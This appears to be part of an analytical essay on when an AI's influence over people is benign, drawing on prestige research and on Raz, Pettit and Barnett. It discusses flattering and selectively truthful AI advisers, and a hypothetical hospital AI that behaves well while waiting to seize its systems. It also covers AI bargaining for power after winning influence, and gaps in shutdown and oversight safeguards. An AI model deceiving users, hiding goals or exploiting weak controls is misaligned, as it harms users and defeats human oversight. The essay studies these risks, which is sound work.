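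If copied habits always last and followers copy the leader half the time, helping spreads only when its benefit is more than four times its cost. If they copy the leader 70 per cent of the time, a benefit slightly more than twice the cost is enough. But if half of those copied habits wear off, the benefit must again be about four times the cost. If followers go along only out of deference and then return to their old ways, none of the copied habits last, and helping can't spread in a large group, however great the benefit.

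In the model, leaders also have a reason to be more generous than other people, because a leader who helps receives a share of what the followers then produce. Henrich and colleagues find that natural selection can favour this extra generosity in small groups. In large groups it disappears if followers sometimes have the same tendency, because many followers then lose from it while only one leader gains.

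An experiment that Henrich and colleagues describe supports part of this account. After a trivia contest, the researchers gave gold stars, ribbons and applause to players they had chosen arbitrarily, though the players thought these rewarded good answers. Pairs of players then took turns to cooperate or cheat in a prisoner's dilemma. The second player copied the first player's move 45 per cent of the time if the first player had a star, and 30 per cent if not. Players with stars cooperated 55 per cent of the time when they went first, compared with 33 per cent for the others. Pairs led by a player with a star earned 80 per cent more. But players with stars cooperated only 13 per cent of the time when they went second, so the star did not make them kinder in general.

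Prestige can benefit followers, but there are several reasons to doubt that an AI's influence would do the same. People may be less willing to follow a machine's example of cooperation. Yasseri and colleagues describe an experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues (2019) in which bots were better than humans at getting partners to cooperate, but lost that advantage when the partners learned that they were bots. People who follow an AI's suggestions may also learn little from them, as happened to Shen and Tamkin's programmers, which would mean a low s. In the model, cooperation spreads because people can compare groups that had different leaders. If everyone followed the same AI, they would have no other group to compare with their own.

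Henrich and colleagues also leave out some conditions the optimistic view depends on. Followers in their model can see exactly what the leader does, but they can't choose a different leader or leave. An AI's influence is benign only if people know what they are getting, defer to the AI where it is competent, and can stop deferring without serious hardship. Someone must also be able to hold the AI, or whoever controls it, to account.

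### Flattery and selective truth

A user makes an informed choice if she defers to an AI because she has seen its record, but not if she defers because it always agrees with her. Sharma and colleagues found that sycophancy was the main way Claude risked distorting users' beliefs.

An AI can also mislead people without flattery or falsehood. Suppose a man asks an AI which of two pensions to choose. Of ten equally important facts, six favour pension A and four favour pension B. The AI tells him all four that favour B and only one that favours A. Every statement is true, so a fact-checker would find nothing wrong, but he picks the worse pension.

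However, advisers have to leave some things out, and few people want to hear more facts than they need. Deferring to someone for a mistaken reason can also turn out well. The players who copied partners with gold stars were wrong about what the stars meant, but their pairs earned more money.

A reasonable test is whether the user would keep deferring to the AI if she knew how it chose what to tell her. The man would probably stop if he learned that the AI's developer earned a fee on every sale of pension B. He would have no reason to stop if the AI had left out only facts that made no difference to his choice. Some people know that a companion chatbot flatters them and enjoy it anyway. Their enjoyment passes the test, but if they take the chatbot's agreement as evidence that a colleague is spying on them, that belief fails it.

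If people would stop deferring to an AI once they knew the facts, their deference is not freely given in the sense the optimistic view requires, even when its results are good. This test is hard to apply because users seldom see how an AI selected its answer. People are also poor at noticing even outright falsehoods, as the persuasion experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues showed, and omissions are harder to notice.

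### When following someone else is justified

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz asks in *The Problem of Authority* what could justify submitting to another person's will. He answers that authority is legitimate when it serves the people who follow it, a view known as the service conception.

Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, sets out Raz's conditions for legitimate authority. The follower must be likely to do better, by the reasons that already apply to her, if she follows the authority than if she tries to act on those reasons directly. It must also be more important that she act well on the matter than that she decide for herself. Finally, she must be able to know that the authority is legitimate. Placani's example is a yacht club board that bans inflatable slides from the marina. The members want the club to run well, and the board can better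 judge what that takes. A member who doesn't care about slides loses nothing important by letting the board decide.

Raz also holds that a legitimate instruction should replace the follower's own weighing of the reasons, because the authority has already taken them into account. Suppose, for example, that an adviser is right about 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions and the user about 70 per cent, with independent mistakes. They disagree on 34 per cent, and the adviser is right on 27 of those 34. If the user always follows the adviser, she is right 90 per cent of the time. If she overrules it in half of their disagreements, chosen at random, she is right only 80 per cent of the time. She benefits from overruling the adviser only if she can tell in which disagreements she is probably right.

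An AI could meet Raz's conditions for some tasks and not others. Yasseri and colleagues cite research by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which workers with AI did better than unaided workers on tasks within the system's abilities and worse on tasks beyond them. People don't always limit their deference to the subjects someone is good at. Henrich and colleagues report that villagers on Yasawa Island in Fiji who considered someone the best yam grower were seven times as willing to learn about yams from that person. They were also two to three times as willing to learn about fishing and medicinal plants from the grower, even after adjustment for how good they thought the grower was at those things.

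Celebrities have a similar influence. When the actor Angelina Jolie wrote about her double mastectomy and the gene that led to it, thousands of women in five countries sought genetic screening. Many may have been right to, but Jolie had no medical training. Brand and Mesoudi's Cornish groups showed that people can separate competence from general esteem when they have recently seen the evidence.

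Placani doubts that people can usually know whether an authority meets Raz's conditions. They may find it useful to act as if it does without good grounds for believing so. It may also be impossible to compare the value of a better decision with the value of deciding for oneself. A woman choosing whether to have a child might choose more wisely by following an AI, but it is unclear how much wiser the choice would have to be to make up for not having made it herself. On some questions, it may be too vague which choice the best reasons support for anyone to say whether the AI improved her decision.

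Raz's account therefore supports substantial deference on tasks whose results people can check, such as writing code or reading scans. It supports much less deference on personal decisions. Claude's users handed over such decisions far more often than they explicitly treated Claude as an authority. For medical or legal advice, how much deference it supports depends on whether someone has tested the system on similar cases and published the results.

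### The price of leaving

Followers can discipline a leader by leaving only if they can leave without too much hardship. Even a Big Man's generosity made leaving harder, because his gifts put people in his debt. The firm in the earlier example would eventually lose 60 a year by giving up AI, so it would tolerate a good deal of bad treatment before doing so.

A defender of useful AI can reply that a firm may stand to lose a lot by giving up AI simply because the AI helps it a lot. A diabetic would suffer terribly without insulin, but nobody concludes that insulin is bad for her. This comparison fits only half of the firm's loss. The firm earned 70 before it adopted AI, earns 100 with it and could now earn only 40 without it. Of the 60 it would lose, 30 is the benefit that AI brought. It would lose the other 30 because its alternative to AI got worse, partly through its competitors' choices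 and partly through its own.

Dependence makes an AI's influence less benign mainly to the extent that losing the AI would leave people worse off than if they had never used it. By this standard, a translation program that a tourist uses for a week is harmless. A companion chatbot may not be, because a lonely user may let friendships lapse and then have nobody to turn to if the chatbot is withdrawn. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini et al., 2024) argues that relationships with AI assistants should preserve people's autonomy and should not rest on unwarranted emotional entanglement or material dependence.

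An individual's freedom to leave may also be worth little if everyone else stays. A woman can refuse to use AI herself, but if every bank uses the same system to decide who gets a mortgage, she can't get one without being assessed by it. She needs some way to challenge its decisions.

### Answerable or merely kind

An AI might make excellent decisions for people and still lack the right to make them. Rondel (2012) argues in *Raz on Authority and Democracy* that the authority of democratic decisions can't come entirely from how sound those decisions tend to be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some theorists think a full right to rule requires rulers and subjects to recognise one another as free and equal. On such views, choosing better policies than a parliament would not by itself give an AI the full right to rule.

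The philosopher Philip Pettit's theory of freedom explains what might be missing. By his definition, which Sparrow (2023) quotes in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the powerful party to take account of the interests and opinions of those affected. Pettit compares a dominated person to a horse whose rider lets it go wherever it likes. The horse isn't free, because the rider can pull on the reins at any time.

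In Pettit's sense, a party dominates people if it could interfere with them and they could not stop it, even if it gained its power entirely by being helpful and has never threatened anyone.

Sparrow applies this to a superintelligent AI that is friendly to humanity. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said in 1970 that if people were lucky, computers might keep them as pets. Sparrow answers that the pets of kind owners are still pets. He accepts that AI can often be used to ask people what they want and then carry out their wishes, but argues that power is compatible with freedom only if people can also check it when the reasons for its use fail to convince them. People could not overthrow a superintelligence the way citizens can ultimately overthrow a government. They would also have a strong incentive to please it, in case it stopped being friendly.

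Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that the same reasoning would make it bad for God to exist, since people could not overthrow a perfectly good God either. He also imagines that humanity, corrupted by luxury, decides to attack any alien civilisation that might become a rival. Humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life if its friendly AI cannot act against human interests, but the AI stops the attack if it can. Luck considers the second outcome better, even though the AI dominates people in it. He adds that children can't control the power their parents have over them, and that removing this power would deprive them of adequate care and intimacy. He concludes that people should want as much freedom as they can have while the right kind of agent is still able to stop them when it ought to.

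Luck gives a good reason to think that preventing a great wrong can sometimes matter more than freedom from domination. But his argument works only for the right kind of agent, and he isn't confident that a friendly AI would be one. People would also have trouble finding out, because they can't infer an agent's motives from a record of good work. A working check on an AI's power can protect them even if they never learn its motives. Parental power has such checks, because courts can intervene and children grow up.

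Pettit's account is a weaker objection to most AI systems in use today, because domination comes in degrees and an adviser whom people can ignore has little capacity to interfere with them. That capacity grows when people let a system act on its own or can no longer manage without it. A developer may also dominate people through an AI that has no aims of its own, for example if it can change what a companion chatbot says to millions of lonely people.

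### An AI that is useful throughout and wants something else

An AI could do well on all these points and still lead people towards a future they would not have chosen. For example, a town might have a popular planner who likes cars and decides which plans the council sees. Every road he proposes shortens journeys by as much as he promised, the council can reject any of them, and the voters can replace him each year. After thirty years nobody can live in the town without a car, even though the planner never lied to anyone or threatened them.

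An AI adviser with its own goals could have the same effect without doing any single thing that people would object to. Suppose each of 200 decisions achieves what people asked for but reduces something they value and don't measure, such as quiet streets, by half a per cent. After all 200, only about 37 per cent of it (0.995²⁰⁰) remains.

One reply is that people get what they asked for every time, so they have little to complain about, and if they dislike the way things are going, they can change what they measure. This reply is strong when people notice changes while they can still reverse them. It is weaker for slow or permanent changes, and weaker still if people rely on the AI to tell them how things are going. Human advisers also have their own aims, but the different biases of a country's thousands of planners partly cancel out, whereas one widely used AI would push every town in the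 same direction.

Barnett, who made the case for AI systems accumulating power lawfully, answers that two parties don't need to share values to benefit from dealing with each other. People buy bread from bakers whose religion and politics they reject. An AI and people with different goals could still each get more of what they want through trade or a negotiated settlement than through war. Barnett thinks such a settlement is likely but not guaranteed.

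A settlement can be better than war for both sides and still leave people much worse off than they are now. Suppose people hold 90 of the 100 units of land and energy that exist, and a powerful AI holds 10. The AI no longer needs people's work and is certain to win a war, which would destroy 5 units and leave people with nothing. The AI could get 95 by fighting, so it will accept only a settlement that gives it more than 95. People can then keep slightly less than 5, which is more than war would leave them but about 85 less than they hold now.

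Barnett could answer that a smaller share of a far richer world might be worth more than a large share of this one. With a 5 per cent share, people would be as well off as before if total output grew eighteenfold, which is possible if AI makes production much more efficient. But the supply of land cannot grow like that. At the population density of Bangladesh, about 1,300 people per square kilometre, today's population would take up roughly 4 per cent of the world's land, which is most of what the settlement would leave them. They would also need food and energy from the day of the settlement, while the growth might take decades.

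Barnett is right that mutual gain doesn't require shared values, which is a good reason to expect that an AI with other goals might prefer bargaining with people to fighting them. But it gives little reason to expect the bargain to leave people better off than they are now, because that depends on what they can still offer or withhold when they negotiate. If people accept a settlement only because the alternative is extinction, they have been coerced, even without violence. An AI that had spent years gaining influence through good work might be able to offer such a settlement.

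### Four cases

The table below applies the four questions to four imaginary AI systems, none of which uses force. The first helps a shopkeeper with her taxes. Independent testers publish its error rate, and she could switch to a rival in an afternoon. The second is a companion chatbot that tells a lonely man he is right about everything, including his quarrel with his sister. The third is the only operator of a region's water supply and does the job very well. The fourth is a hospital's AI technician, which does excellent work while it waits for a chance to take control of the hospital's computers.

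| AI system | Is the deference informed? | Does it follow competence? | Can people withdraw it? | Is the powerful party answerable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax adviser with rivals | Yes | Yes, on tax | Easily | Largely, through rivals and testers |
| Flattering companion | No | No | At a painful cost | Little, unless the law constrains its developer |
| Only operator of the water supply | Yes, if its record is public | Yes | No | Only if someone can replace it |
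| Technician waiting for an opportunity | No | Yes, so far | Easily, for now | Only until it can defeat the controls |

The tax adviser is close to what the optimists have in mind. It could still have its own goals and steer thousands of shops in ways that serve those goals, but each shopkeeper can compare its advice with other advice.

The man with the companion would probably not trust its view of the quarrel if he knew it would have sided with his sister had she asked. He might still find the companion very hard to give up. He also depends on the developer, which could change the companion's character or withdraw it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

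The water operator's influence is neither deceptive nor undeserved, so whether it is benign depends on whether anyone can hold the operator to account. If a public body can inspect the operator's decisions, overrule them and bring in a replacement, people depend on the operator much as they depend on any utility. If no one else understands the pumps any more, the region relies on the operator's goodwill. In Pettit's terms, the operator then dominates the region, however well it runs the water supply.

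The technician is the hardest case. The manager knows how good its work is but not what purpose that work serves. She would withdraw her trust at once if she found out, but by then she may no longer be able to.

The absence of force is therefore weak evidence that an AI's influence is benign, since neither the tax adviser nor the technician uses force. Using force doesn't settle the question either. A tax office can seize property, but citizens can appeal to a court and vote for different taxes, so Pettit would not say that a well-run tax office dominates them.

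### Safeguards and their costs

Some societies that rely on prestige also work to limit it. Henrich and colleagues report that hunters in the Kalahari share arrowheads and credit a kill to the arrowhead's owner, who may not have been on the hunt. The band makes fun of the meat to keep the hunter modest, and after several successes in a row a man may stop hunting for a while to avoid envy. The band presumably gets less meat as a result of these customs.

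Checked accuracy helps people to make informed choices and to defer to the AI where it is competent. The main drawback is the labour involved. If an AI gives a wrong answer 1 per cent of the time, a checker has to examine 299 randomly chosen answers to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one mistake. At ten minutes each, this takes about 50 hours. The checker also has to look for important omissions, which takes longer than confirming that each statement is true.

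Requiring a person to approve every decision can make the decisions worse, even though it may seem safer. Yasseri and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), which found that people working with AI did better on average than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were in decision-making tasks, while content creation showed larger gains. Where the AI is clearly better than people, an organisation may do better to check a sample of its decisions afterwards and let the rest stand.

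**Rival suppliers** make it cheaper to leave any one system. The firm that earns 100 with its favourite AI and 90 with the best rival could give the rival a tenth of its work, losing about 1 a year but knowing that the alternative worked. Competition provides less protection if the rivals resemble each other. Yasseri and colleagues cite evidence that language models make people's contributions more alike, so several AI-generated opinions may be less varied than one would expect from their number.

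**Practised withdrawal** protects people against the loss of all AI systems at once. If the firm worked without AI for one day a month, it would lose about one-thirtieth of the 60 that AI adds to its yearly earnings, or about 2. If the practice preserved enough skill for the firm to earn 55 without AI instead of 40, the cost of giving up AI would fall from 60 to 45. For the firm, this looks like cheap insurance. The practice would be riskier for a hospital, because patients might come to harm on the days without AI, so it would have to practise on less urgent work or in simulations.

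**Revocable permissions** keep an AI answerable for what it does. The water operator might have to renew its authority every year with a body that could refuse. Renewal slows useful work, and the body needs staff who understand the system well enough to judge it. The power to revoke also does little good if nobody uses it quickly, as OpenAI found when it was slow to stop a training run in September.

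None of these measures fully protects people from an AI that stays useful while pursuing other goals. Rival advisers with different biases would help most, if someone compared the plans each left out. People would also have to review the combined effect of many small decisions from time to time, using information that did not come from the AI. This would require them to agree on what they wanted, which towns and countries often find difficult.

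The safeguards can also work against one another. An AI that people can shut down at any moment has little to gain from good behaviour, so some writers propose giving AI systems secure rights. Promising a year's notice before any withdrawal would give the AI more to gain from honest work. But a hostile AI that received such notice would know how long it had to act.
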